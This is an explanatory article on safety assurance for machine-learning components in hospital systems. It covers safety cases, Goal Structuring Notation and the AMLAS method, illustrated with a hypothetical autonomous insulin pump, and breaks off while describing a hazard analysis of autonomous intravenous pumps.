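# Safety assurance of machine learning in hospitals: safety cases, autonomous intravenous medication and clinician oversight

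## What a safety case is and why learned software is hard to fit into one

Safety assurance means showing, with reasons and evidence that other people can check, that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers in nuclear power, rail and defence do this in a document called a safety case. Hospitals in England must now write safety cases for their information systems, but some hospital software now learns its behaviour from the records of past patients instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It therefore lacks the written description of what the software should do that a safety case usually relies on.

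This section explains its terms using the example of an intensive care infusion pump that delivers insulin into a vein. An ordinary pump delivers insulin at the rate a nurse enters, but this one reads the patient's blood glucose, calculates a new rate every hour and applies it without anyone's approval. Engineers call this a closed loop, meaning that the device measures the patient and adjusts the treatment itself. A machine-learning component, whose behaviour comes from a fit to data, calculates the rate. The motor, alarm and screen are conventional engineering.

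### Hazards, risk and barriers

Insulin lowers blood glucose. Too much can push glucose so low that the patient has a seizure, suffers brain damage or dies, and a sedated patient cannot report the early symptoms.

A hazard is a situation that could lead to patient harm if nobody controls it. For the pump, one hazard is that insulin flows faster than the patient needs, and a resulting seizure is the harm. A cause is whatever sets the hazard off, and one hazard usually has several. The glucose sensor might read too high, a nurse might stop the patient's liquid feed with no record of it in the pump, or the learned component might compute a bad rate from good readings. In practice, people blur these terms. White (2019), in *A Structured Methodology for Systematically Describing Health Informatics Hazards*, argued that health organisations do not understand the idea of a hazard well, although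 the national standards for health software have been based on it since 2009.

Severity is how bad the harm would be, likelihood is how probable it is, and risk is the two taken together. A clinical safety case report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard* combines them in a grid, with likelihood down the side and severity across the top:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
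|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A score of 4 or 5 is unacceptable, and 3 is acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. A 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing the risk further would outweigh the benefit, and a 1 needs no action. One death counts as major and several deaths as catastrophic. An overdose hazard that could kill one patient therefore scores 5 if it is almost certain to occur and no lower than 2 however unlikely it becomes. The likelihood levels are defined in words without frequencies ("medium" means "possible"), so two careful assessors could rate the likelihood of the same hazard differently. They may have little evidence to resolve the difference for a learned component, since its behaviour in an unusual kind of patient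 may depend on a handful of records.

To reduce a risk, engineers write safety requirements, which are testable statements of what a system or component must do, or never do, to control a hazard. One requirement for the pump might be that it stops insulin within one minute of a glucose reading below 4 millimoles per litre. A tester can check this by feeding in a false low reading and timing the motor. "The pump doses accurately" would not work as a requirement, because nobody could say what result would fail it.

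A safety barrier is anything that keeps a cause from producing a hazard, or a hazard from producing harm. Examples include a fixed cap on the insulin rate, a low-glucose alarm and a nurse who takes a blood sample by hand. Asking what could defeat several barriers at once is more informative than counting them. If the alarm and the dosing software read the same sensor, a falsely high reading makes both fail. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, list the search for such single points of failure among the established safety principles that still hold for autonomous systems.

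The nurse is a safety barrier that the machine's own good record can weaken. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss a problem it did not flag, because one trusts the machine. A nurse whose pump has been right for three weeks has good reason to check it less often. A safety argument that relies on the nurse therefore needs evidence of how nurses behave when working with such a pump, because a procedure telling them to check it does not show that they do.

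### The argument and its parts

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Test reports alone are not enough because, as Habli, Sujan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models*, evidence is rarely conclusive. The evidence rests on technical and organisational assumptions, and somebody has to explain how far it supports the claim so that others can accept or reject the reasoning.

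Engineers used to write these arguments almost entirely as prose, according to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*. Researchers at York devised Goal Structuring Notation in the early 1990s as an alternative. It is a diagram language that links safety claims to sub-claims, context, assumptions and evidence. The current definition is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering association. It includes a fragment of an argument for a hypothetical insulin pump, which proceeds hazard by hazard. A version for the intensive-care pump, in words, might run:

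- Claim: The pump is acceptably safe for setting insulin rates for adults in this intensive care unit.
- Context: The pump's design documents, a description of the unit and its patients, and the list of credible hazards.
- Assumption: The list contains every credible hazard.
- Strategy: Argue over each hazard on the list in turn.
- Sub-claim, for the overdose hazard: The pump stops insulin within one minute of a glucose reading below 4 millimoles per litre.
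- Evidence: The report of bench tests with simulated low readings.

In the diagram, each claim (called a "goal" in the notation) is a rectangle, the strategy is a parallelogram, the assumption is an oval with an A beside it, and the evidence is a circle. Arrows with solid heads run from a claim down to whatever supports it. Arrows with hollow heads attach context and assumptions, which apply to everything below that point. A small hollow diamond under a claim marks a line of argument that the engineer has not yet developed. A full case for the pump would have a branch for every hazard on the list, and most branches would need several layers of sub-claims before they reached evidence.

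Writing the argument out like this is useful largely because it makes the argument easy to attack. The argument assumes that the hazard list is complete. If the list omits one hazard, the top claim can be false even when every test passes. The evidence is also limited, because simulated readings test the software and the motor but not the sensor. A sensor that reads 7 when the true value is 3 will never trigger the stop. The SCSC standard provides symbols for recording such attacks. A critic can rebut a claim with a counter-argument or undercut it with contrary evidence, and the challenged element stays marked as defeated until someone answers the challenge. According to the standard, drawing an argument in the notation does not make it true.

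SCSC's own pump example, offered only as a simplified illustration, shows how weak an answer to a safety concern can be. One concern is that a patient might alter the pump, so that the design documents no longer describe the device in use. The answer given is that these patients are generally responsible, nobody has reported tampering, and the pump's internal checks would very probably reveal it. The absence of reports means little if nobody was looking. The claim about internal checks is stronger, because an engineer can test it by tampering with a pump and seeing whether the alarm sounds.

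The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. The oil and rail industries followed after their own disasters. HSJ (2013) recounts that inquiries into those disasters found that good outcome figures and compliance with prescriptive rules had not been enough. The Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management* (2013) applies the same reasoning to hospitals, which have traditionally judged their safety by counting errors and harm. A ward with no insulin deaths last year may have a sound process or may have been lucky, and the count does not show which. Under a safety-case regime, the operator has to explain why harm is unlikely and show that it has reduced the risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (THIS Institute, *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety*). A regulator then grants a licence or asks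 for more work.

Habli and colleagues note that safety cases are mandatory in British defence, nuclear power and rail. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, also require them for health software in England. But the Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* warned that a safety case can become a paper exercise, remote from everyday work and written by the wrong people.

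### Why an accurate component can be unsafe

Developers of learned software usually report accuracy or a similar measure, but that number alone is not enough to fill the evidence circle, because it does not show how the errors are distributed. Suppose tests find that the pump's learned component gets 5 per cent of its hourly decisions wrong. If the errors fall at random, the pump has a chance to correct each one at the next hourly reading, and the probability of six wrong hours in a row is 0.05 to the sixth power, or about one in 64 million. The component would also score 95 per cent if one in twenty patients on the unit had failing kidneys, which clear insulin slowly, and it was wrong for them every hour of their stay and right for everybody else.

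The harm from a dosing error also depends on its direction. An insulin rate that is slightly too low lets glucose drift upwards for an hour, but one that is too high by the same amount may leave less than an hour to act if the patient's glucose is already near the bottom of the range. Much also depends on whether staff detect the error and respond in time. An overdose that begins at three in the morning with the sensor unplugged is more dangerous than one that sets off a working alarm beside a nurse.

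Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, separate claims about safety from claims about performance or reliability. A safety claim holds only for a particular system, with a particular role for the learned component, in a particular environment. Their main example is a car that must recognise stop signs. They require correct detection in 95 per cent of video frames within 80 metres of a sign, and they derive those figures from braking distance, camera frame rate and the number of detections that the car's decision software needs. With a different car or a slower camera, 95 per cent might be useless. McDermid and colleagues make the same point with a humanoid robot, which can present different hazards in a factory and a retirement home even if it is physically identical in both.

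### What changes when the behaviour comes from data

With conventional pump software, someone writes a specification of what the program must do, a programmer implements it, and a tester checks the program against it. Any mismatch is a defect. Machine learning removes the specification, and how it does so depends on the kind of learning.

In supervised learning, the developer starts with examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each pairing an input x with the desired output y. For the pump, each x might hold a patient's recent glucose readings, weight, feed rate and current insulin dose, and each y the rate that an experienced nurse then chose. The developer supposes that some unknown function f produced the outputs and searches for a function h that approximates it. The search minimises a loss, a number that measures how far h is from the recorded answers, such as the average of (h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². The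 developer wants h to generalise, which means giving good answers for patients who were not among the examples. This method already raises two safety problems. The recorded answers include the nurses' mistakes, and the squared loss penalises one unit of insulin too many and one too few equally, though the first is far more dangerous.

Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward over time, without a right answer attached to each example. The program's policy is a rule that maps the patient's recorded state to an action such as "raise the rate by one unit". Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward for one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The method suits treatments in which a dose now affects the choices available in six hours. It also makes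 safety depend on how the reward is defined, and McDermid and colleagues give the choice of a proper reward function as an example of what safety requirements have to shape. If the pump earns one point for every hour with glucose between 6 and 10, a policy that holds the patient at 6.1 earns the maximum reward, but a small sensor error can then take the patient below that range. The reward does not account for that hazard unless the designer includes it.

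Under either method, machine learning replaces detailed specifications with representative data sets, as Paterson and colleagues describe it. A gap in the data is therefore like a missing requirement, except that nobody can find it by reading. The samples that matter most for safety are often the hardest to obtain. For example, a unit that manages insulin well will have few records of severely low blood sugar.

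A developer could test the component against the written table of insulin rates that many intensive care units already use, but the table is not an adequate specification. A component that always agreed with it would add nothing, and wherever the two differ, the developer cannot tell from the table which is right.

Performance then depends on the patients as well as the component. Suppose the pump's software was trained at a hospital that feeds its patients continuously through a tube, and the pump is moved to one that feeds them in separate meals. A glucose reading of 9 mmol/L just after a meal means something different from the same reading during continuous feeding. The software has not changed and no part has broken, but the test results from the first hospital are much weaker evidence of how the pump will perform at the second.

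Errors in learned software are also harder to foresee. An engineer who reads the line "if glucose is below 4, stop the motor" knows what the pump will do for every reading below 4. Engineers can seldom read a large learned function this way, so testers have to sample its behaviour. Ten inputs with only ten coarse levels each allow ten billion combinations, and a test on 100,000 patient-hours covers at most one in 100,000 of them. Many combinations never occur in a living patient, but nobody has a list of those that do. A conventional cap on the rate helps and is easy to add, and any sensible pump would have one. However, it only stops doses that are too high for everyone, and a dose under the cap can still be too high for a particular patient.

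McDermid and colleagues hold that established safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but need to be supplemented. Paterson and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that paper, write that the established methods for assuring conventional software components do not apply to learned ones, and propose a six-stage method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). The two positions are compatible if the first is read as applying to the whole system and the second to the learned component. Engineers can still list the pump's hazards, score them and place barriers much as they always did. The difficulty is in showing that the learned component meets its safety requirements, because engineers who once checked code against a specification now have to defend the choice of data, the training and the tests.

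## A six-stage method for arguing that a learned component is safe

AMLAS organises that defence into six stages, which follow the usual order of building a model. At each stage, the team writes part of the safety case alongside the development work. Paterson and colleagues supply a template for every part, called an argument pattern. Each pattern is a Goal Structuring Notation diagram with blanks in curly brackets, which the team fills in with its own component, requirements and evidence. Engineers often reuse arguments from earlier safety cases, which is dangerous when the new system differs from the old one in a way that matters. A pattern lets them reuse the structure of an argument, but they still have to fill in the details for the new system.

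| Stage | What goes in | What comes out as evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | The safety requirements that fall to the component | The component meets those requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; results of checking them | The model's requirements capture what the component's requirements intended |
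| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log of how the team made them; validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | The model's requirements; development and internal test data | The model; a development log; internal test results | The team developed the model adequately |
| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and the verification data | Test results, sometimes mathematical proofs; a justification of the data | The model meets each requirement on cases new to it |
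| 6. Deployment | The model; the system and environment descriptions; the hardware specification | A log of assumptions; a hardware check; integration test results | The requirements still hold once the model is part of the system |

Teams usually return to earlier stages. After a bad verification result, they may collect more data or rewrite a requirement.

The following example is hypothetical, and all its clinical figures are invented. The intensive-care pump now has a sensor that reads glucose every five minutes and a learned model that predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. Conventional software stops the insulin when the prediction is too low.

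### From a patient hazard to a number

The work starts before AMLAS, with an ordinary hazard analysis of the whole pump. One hazard is that insulin keeps flowing while the patient's glucose is falling towards a dangerous level. The pump already stops when measured glucose drops below 4 mmol/L, but insulin already in the blood keeps working. If it works for another 20 minutes, and glucose in a bad fall drops by 0.05 mmol/L a minute, a patient at 4.0 when the motor stops will fall to 3.0. To keep the patient at 4 or above, the pump has to predict the fall and stop at least 20 minutes before glucose would reach 4.

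In stage 1 the team decides how much of this job the learned component will do and how often it may fail. The unit expects 200 such falls a year. Its clinicians will accept one missed fall in five years, because the stop at 4 remains as a second barrier. That is one miss in 1,000, so the requirement is: "The component shall give warning at least 20 minutes before glucose falls below 4 mmol/L, in all but 1 in 1,000 such falls." A second requirement limits needless stops, which let glucose drift upwards, to one per patient per day. Neither requirement depends on machine learning, and a nurse with a chart could in principle meet both. Paterson and colleagues also limit false detections as well as misses for their stop-sign detector, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind.

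The argument pattern for this stage records an assumption that the hazard analysis found the right requirements, and none of the next four stages tests that assumption.

In stage 2 the team restates the requirements in terms of the model's output. The model predicts a number in mmol/L, so the team has to define which predictions count as a warning. For example, the conventional software could stop the insulin whenever the prediction is under 4.5 mmol/L. The threshold is 0.5 mmol/L above 4.0 because a model that errs equally often in both directions would predict values above 4.0 for about half of the borderline falls.

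Three predictions arrive in time to be useful, at 30, 25 and 20 minutes before glucose falls below 4 mmol/L. They share most of their input, so they will often miss the same falls. If each missed 10 per cent of falls, all three would therefore miss the same fall more often than the 1 in 1,000 expected from independent predictions. For this reason, the performance requirement applies to each fall rather than each prediction. In at least 999 of every 1,000 falls below 4 mmol/L, at least one of the three predictions shall be under 4.5 mmol/L. False warnings stop the insulin needlessly. The model makes 288 predictions a day, so one false warning a day is a rate of about 0.35 per cent, and even a 1 per cent rate would interrupt the insulin about three times a day.

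Neither requirement includes average error, the figure a developer would probably quote first. Because most readings come from stable patients, a model that always predicted no change could have a small average error and still miss nearly every fall.

Paterson and colleagues advise that a single number can rarely define safe performance. Their own example does not quite fit this advice, because it sets a threshold of 0.90 on one composite score that combines missed signs, false signs and position errors. They add that the team must show that a model passing the threshold also meets the original requirements. Keeping the measures separate, as in the pump example, avoids that extra step and prevents a good score on false warnings from offsetting a bad one on misses.

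The model also needs a robustness requirement, so that its performance holds when conditions vary within stated limits. For the car, these conditions include rain, fog and damage to the sign. For the pump, they might be kidney function (normal, impaired or on dialysis), feeding (continuous, in meals or just stopped), steroid treatment (yes or no) and missing sensor readings (none, one or three). Clinicians then review whether a model that met all these requirements would protect patients. Alternatively, the team simulates a pump whose predictions are as bad as the requirements permit and examines what happens to the simulated patients.

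### Data in place of a specification

Paterson and colleagues sort data requirements under four headings. The first is relevance, which is how closely the data resemble what the component will meet in use. Their stop-sign images come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that do not exist on British roads. The pump needs records of adults in intensive care who had the same type of sensor and similar feeding.

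Hospital records have a less obvious relevance problem, because they come from wards where nurses were watching the patients. When glucose was at 5 and still falling, a nurse usually cut the insulin and the glucose recovered. A model fitted to those records may learn that a falling reading of 5 tends to come back up. It would then give no warning, and the pump would keep delivering insulin with nobody there to cut it. One remedy is to require every record to include the insulin rate over time, and the test data to include falls during which nobody changed the rate.

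Data are complete if they cover the conditions in the robustness requirement. Paterson and colleagues want samples of every viable combination of these conditions. Their six road conditions give 1,728 combinations, and the pump's four give 54. Even 54 is hard to cover, because a year of records from one hospital may not include a dialysis patient on steroids whose feed has just stopped and whose sensor has dropped three readings.

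Accuracy covers errors in collecting, processing and labelling the data. For the pump, each example is labelled with the sensor's own reading half an hour later. If the sensor reads 0.8 too high in patients with poor circulation, the model will learn to predict the faulty reading, and it will pass any test that uses the same sensor. The team needs laboratory blood samples to catch this error.

Balance means having enough examples of each kind. Developers can discard some of the stable hours or add simulated falls. Similarly, for the car, Paterson and colleagues remove some speed-limit signs and generate synthetic images of heavy rain. A simulated fall is only as accurate as the theory of physiology behind it. Discarding stable hours also makes falls look more common than they are, so the team has to measure needless stops on data with the real proportion of falls.

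The team divides the data into a development set, an internal test set that the developers use to compare candidate models, and a verification set that the developers never see. For the pump, the team has to divide the data by patient. If Monday's readings from one patient are in the development set and Tuesday's are in the verification set, the model may do well on Tuesday's readings because it was already fitted to that patient.

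In stage 4, developers train many candidate models and keep a log of why they chose each type of model, setting and training technique. Cost and speed also influence these choices, so developers must show in the log that they did not compromise the safety requirements. The log is weak evidence by itself because the developers are describing their own decisions, but an independent tester can use it to decide where to look.

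Several candidates may pass the internal tests. One might miss fewer falls, while another makes fewer needless interruptions to the insulin. Paterson and colleagues suggest choosing a Pareto-optimal model, one that no other candidate beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. If there are several such models, clinicians have to decide how many needless interruptions one prevented fall is worth.

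### How much testing is enough

In stage 5, people independent of the developers test the chosen model on the verification data. Even if the model misses no falls, the team still has to work out what that result proves.

Let the true miss rate be p, and let the verification data contain n independent falls. The chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest miss rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

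n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 falls with no misses. One miss among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 1 in 630, and the team would then need about 4,750 falls in total, with no second miss. A unit with 200 falls a year would take 15 years to collect 3,000.

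This bound assumes that the 3,000 falls are independent. If they come from 100 patients with 30 falls each, and the model either always works or always fails for a given patient, the team has in effect tested only 100 cases, and the bound is 3 in 100. The effective number of cases usually lies between 100 and 3,000. A standard correction from survey statistics divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of falls per patient and ρ measures how alike one patient's falls are, from 0 to 1. With m = 30 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 falls are equivalent to about 770 independent cases, and the bound is roughly 1 in 260. Counting individual sensor readings as cases would overstate the evidence even more, because neighbouring readings are nearly identical.

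The bound is also much weaker for any small group of patients. If one fall in 20 happens to a patient with failing kidneys, only 150 of 3,000 falls come from that group. Missing none of those 150 bounds the group's miss rate at 1 in 50.

Paterson and colleagues recommend that the verification data over-represent realistic but difficult cases, and that whoever gathers them adopt an adversarial mindset. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the failure rate on such data is not the rate to expect on the ward. The pump's testers would therefore want two sets, one with the ordinary mix of patients to estimate the failure rate and a harder one to find weaknesses. If the model failed and the developers repaired it, the testers would also need fresh data, because the calculation assumes that the test data are independent of the model, and they no longer are once the model has been tuned to pass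 that test.

Mathematical proof can supplement testing. Paterson and colleagues describe a tool called DeepCert, which can show that fog below a stated level never changes the model's answer for any image in the verification set. The equivalent for the pump would be a proof that a sensor error of up to 0.3 mmol/L never cancels the warning for any recorded fall in glucose. Such proofs cover only inputs close to the tested cases. They also take too much computation for many industrial neural networks, although a glucose predictor might be small enough.

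### Putting the model into the pump

In stage 6 the team lists all its assumptions about the hardware, the inputs and the patients, and checks them against the real system. For example, the pump's small processor might store the model's numbers at lower precision than the developers' computers did. Paterson and colleagues describe the same problem in a car and address it by rerunning the verification tests on the actual hardware. The team repeats the checks for every later update.

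They then distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring compares the component's performance with its safety requirements during use, and the wider system needs a fallback for when performance drops. For the pump, the fallback could be a nurse taking over the decision. But the model's predictions are hard to monitor because the pump acts on them. If the model predicts 3.8 and the pump stops the insulin, and glucose then settles at 4.6, the record doesn't show whether the model prevented a fall or raised a false alarm. Missed falls are easier to count because they end in a low reading.

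Offline monitoring checks whether the safety requirements themselves are still right. If the unit changes how it feeds patients, both the estimate of 200 falls a year and the limit of 1 in 1,000 that the team derived from it may no longer hold.

### What manufacturers and the NHS found missing

For *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) held three one-hour workshops on the method with each of two manufacturers of health software. One company's model acts as a second reader of mammograms. The other company's model predicts which patients are likely to need unplanned care, and the company's staff then coach those patients.

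Both companies accepted that safety has to start from the whole clinical system, and both expected to be able to supply what stage 1 requires. They already trained models in repeated cycles and tested them on held-back data. However, neither derived its model's requirements from the hazards of the wider system. Instead, they set performance targets and assumed that meeting them would make the model safe. The first company found it hard to separate better performance from better safety, though it added that overall safety depends on more than the model's metrics. The second wanted no missed cases linked to extreme events such as death, and an "area under the curve" above 0.80. The area under the curve is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who will need care above a random patient who will not. At 0.80, the model ranks one such pair in five the wrong way round, and the metric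 cannot be used to identify the patients in those pairs.

Neither company set explicit requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The second company also warned that spare data for verification might be hard to obtain.

The reviewers found gaps in AMLAS as well. It did not specify where clinicians should take part, included no explicit test for fairness between groups of patients, and did not explicitly define a role for the hospital. It also gave too little detail on monitoring and modification after deployment. The reviewers concluded that the method suits healthcare if guidance for the sector is added. This conclusion is cautious, but the evidence for it is thin. The reviewers consulted only two companies, and they themselves included employees of two health-technology firms and one of the designers of AMLAS. The workshops collected opinions about the method, and neither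 company built a safety case with it as part of the review.

NHS Digital, then responsible for the health service's national information systems, supplied the extra guidance. Its *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, lists six points at which clinicians should contribute, from describing the clinical pathway to judging whether the data are fit for use. NHS Digital warns that a high score may hide poor performance on rare conditions. It also warns manufacturers not to assume that historical records are free of bias just because they come from the hospital that will use the model.

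The guidance also covers data drift, a change over time in the patients or their measurements that makes the training data less representative. The manufacturer should write a drift requirement in stage 2 and show in stage 6 that the system meets it, but NHS Digital does not suggest how much drift is too much. For qualities such as explainability and trust, NHS Digital accepts that the criteria may be largely qualitative and recommends that engineers, clinicians and safety specialists agree on them early. Two years later, Paterson and colleagues still listed precise metrics, the justification of data requirements and monitoring throughout a system's life as open questions.

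### The hospital's half of the argument

A manufacturer can argue that its predictor is safe on a unit that feeds patients continuously, uses a particular sensor and has a nurse who answers alarms within ten minutes. Only the hospital can show that its unit meets these conditions. Under English standards, the manufacturer and the hospital therefore write separate safety cases. AMLAS was written mainly from the developer's perspective, but the reviewers saw hospital deployment as a joint responsibility.

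The mammogram company runs its current model at each new site and recalibrates it there if its performance requires it. It then freezes the model and monitors it, and a multidisciplinary team approves changes that affect the safety of the wider system. Recalibration may be sensible, but it changes the component, so some of the verification evidence then describes a slightly different model from the one in use. NHS Digital recommends that the manufacturer and hospital agree in advance who will integrate the model, monitor it and manage changes. If a manufacturer claims that it can integrate and monitor the model without the hospital's input, NHS Digital wants clear evidence.

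The review and the guidance both came out of a joint project, described on the University of York's page *Safety Assurance FRamework for Machine Learning in the Healthcare Domain (SAFR)*. The project later produced "deployment patterns" to support organisations that adopt these systems. The page mentions the patterns but doesn't describe them, so it is hard to judge how much work they would save a hospital.

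*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill, White and four co-authors, 2025) makes an argument of this kind for a product that already had regulatory approval. According to the paper, approval gives confidence in how the developers built a system, but new hazards can arise from how a hospital fits it into its clinical pathway or combines it with other systems. Paterson and colleagues mention one such hazard from prostate cancer software in clinical use. The software correctly classified a sample as positive but marked too little of the tissue on its map. A test that measures only classification accuracy would count this as a success, yet a pathologist who trusted the map might underestimate how far the cancer extends. Nobody had identified the hazard at the design stage, and the team returned to the hazard analysis after it was discovered.

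Clare Verrill, one of the authors, has since led an evaluation of AI-assisted prostate biopsy reporting. In the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), she called the results vital evidence that the NHS can introduce the technology safely alongside expert histopathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue. A hospital could cite an evaluation like this in its safety case, but it would still need some reason to think its own pathologists use the software as those in the study did.

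### Limits of the method and wider arguments

AMLAS is mainly for offline supervised learning, where training ends before use begins. If the glucose predictor kept learning on the ward, every update would put the stage 5 results in doubt. Reinforcement learning supplies no labels, so the accuracy requirement in stage 3 is hard to apply, although one group has used AMLAS on a sepsis dosing recommender of that type. Paterson and colleagues also exclude generative systems such as large language models, which is understandable because no list of 54 conditions could cover what clinicians might type into one.

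The method also covers only the learned component, and even a perfectly verified predictor does not help if staff have silenced the alarm. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge this and would combine AMLAS with guidance on the whole system, such as their own Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE).

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) argument. According to the University of York's *The BIG Argument*, it combines AMLAS and SACE with a third method, Principles-based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE), so that a team argues about safety alongside other ethical questions. In the pump's case, AMLAS would cover the glucose predictor and SACE the pump at the bedside. The team could then use the ethical argument to address whether the unit may use a pump that makes most patients safer but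 works less well for those on dialysis, which neither AMLAS nor SACE settles. AMLAS alone is not suitable for frontier and general-purpose models, but York presents the BIG argument as suitable for them too.

Others are working directly on safety cases for those models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) re-examines the foundations of these safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the arguments in use, and one type, the comparative argument, would suit hospitals. In this type of argument, the evidence for safety is that a system is no worse than a baseline. The pump's makers could compare low readings in patients on the pump with those in patients whose nurses follow the written table, without needing to know the correct dose at every moment. However, the argument depends on the baseline being acceptable,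 and a system that is no worse on average can still be worse for some patients.

### Whether the argument only confirms what its authors believe

Someone who builds an argument for safety already knows its conclusion. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a forum post about frontier AI, objects that this rewards motivated reasoning and may produce false assurance at considerable cost. The concern also applies to medicine. The pump's makers could move the warning threshold after seeing the test results, dismiss the falls that the model missed as sensor faults, or count 3,000 falls from 100 patients as 3,000 independent cases, and the finished diagram would look just as complete. The Health Foundation's warning about paper exercises concerned the same danger, and the workshops with manufacturers give it some support. The company that predicts unplanned care said that engineers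 want to deploy models and may regard safety as extra work, and it wanted the least time-consuming form of communication.

The reply, also in the same post, is that writing out the reasoning makes researchers confront assumptions and rare failures that a standard evaluation might miss. The calculation about repeated falls is a fair example. A claim that the verification data are sufficient gives people a reason to ask how many patients the data came from, which an accuracy figure in a brochure does not. AMLAS also keeps the verification data away from the developers, which removes one of the easier ways for them to fool themselves.

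The reply is persuasive, but only if the reader is willing to reject the argument and has access to the data behind it. The evidence that Paterson and colleagues cite for AMLAS concerns whether teams can apply it, in projects such as a pedestrian-braking system and a wildfire alert, and does not compare harm with and without the method. In the meantime, a team can at least set its warning threshold, its rules for excluding data and its way of counting patients before anyone opens the verification set.

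## Finding the hazards of an autonomous insulin pump in intensive care

Users of AMLAS start with a list of hazards and assume it is right. The project Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM) aimed to find such hazards for an insulin pump in intensive care. Mark Sujan, a specialist in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment and each other), led a team of safety engineers, NHS Digital staff and clinicians from Royal Derby Hospital. They studied how staff in one intensive care unit give intravenous infusions and asked what would change if a pump managed insulin itself. The project's final report appeared in 2022.

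### The reason for automating

A nurse who starts an insulin infusion by hand has to check about 70 pieces of information on the patient, the nurse, the prescription and the syringe, according to *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022). If a nurse slips on one item in 1,000, and the slips are independent, the chance of at least one slip in a full check is 1 − 0.999⁷⁰, or about 7 per cent. A computer that compares barcodes does not make slips caused by tiredness or distraction.

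Published error rates seem to strengthen the case for automation further. Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, cite a 2013 review of 91 studies in which observers watched staff give drugs. Counting doses given at the wrong time, median error rates ranged from 8.6 to 28.3 per cent for drugs in general and from 48 to 53 per cent for intravenous drugs. An autonomous pump would take over setting the rate, and in one study cited by Park, You and colleagues (2023), in *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control*, a wrong rate accounted for 536 of 925 intravenous errors.

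These rates depend heavily on what the observers count as an error. Dominic Furniss, a member of the SAM team, had earlier worked on a study of 16 English hospital trusts that separated errors from minor or deliberate departures from the rules, called discrepancies. In 2015 and 2016, two observers at each trust, usually a nurse and a pharmacist, compared 2,008 infusions with the prescription and local policy. They found discrepancies in 53 per cent of infusions, errors in 11.5 per cent, and errors that could have harmed the patient in 1.1 per cent. They did not observe single injections, which partly explains why their error rate is lower than most.

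The same study gives a reason to doubt that automation will help much. Smart pumps compare the programmed rate with preset limits in a drug library, yet errors affected 10.3 per cent of infusions with a smart pump and 10.8 per cent with other pumps. The library had no suitable entry for a third of the smart-pump infusions. When it did have one, staff bypassed it about one time in six. The study didn't assign pumps at random, so it can't show how the two types would compare in identical conditions, but it gives little support to the idea that more advanced pumps reduce errors.

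### Three versions of one pump

Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020) adapted the car industry's scale of driving automation, which runs from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full), to describe what a pump might do on its own in *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. The project analysed pumps at levels 1, 2 and 5, all treating the same imaginary patient, a 68-year-old with type 2 diabetes who has developed sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) after pneumonia.

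| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before the infusion | The nurse checks everything by hand | Barcodes identify the patient, nurse, prescription and syringe | As at level 2 |
| Starting | The nurse enters the programme and limits, then presses a button | The pump programmes itself and selects its limits, with no final human confirmation | As at level 2, but the pump also selects the protocol that best fits the patient's record |
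| Changing the rate | The nurse reviews blood results and follows a protocol | The pump follows a preset protocol and calls the nurse if known factors, such as steroids, may make it fail | The pump measures glucose continuously and works out its own protocol for this patient, within the limits |

The label "level 5" overstates the pump's independence. A level 5 car never needs a driver, but this pump works within preset limits, relies on a nurse to load the syringe and prompts the nurse to take over when it cannot control the patient's glucose.

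The team chose insulin because people without clinical training understand blood sugar and the protocol is fairly simple. It then analysed the pump using three methods.

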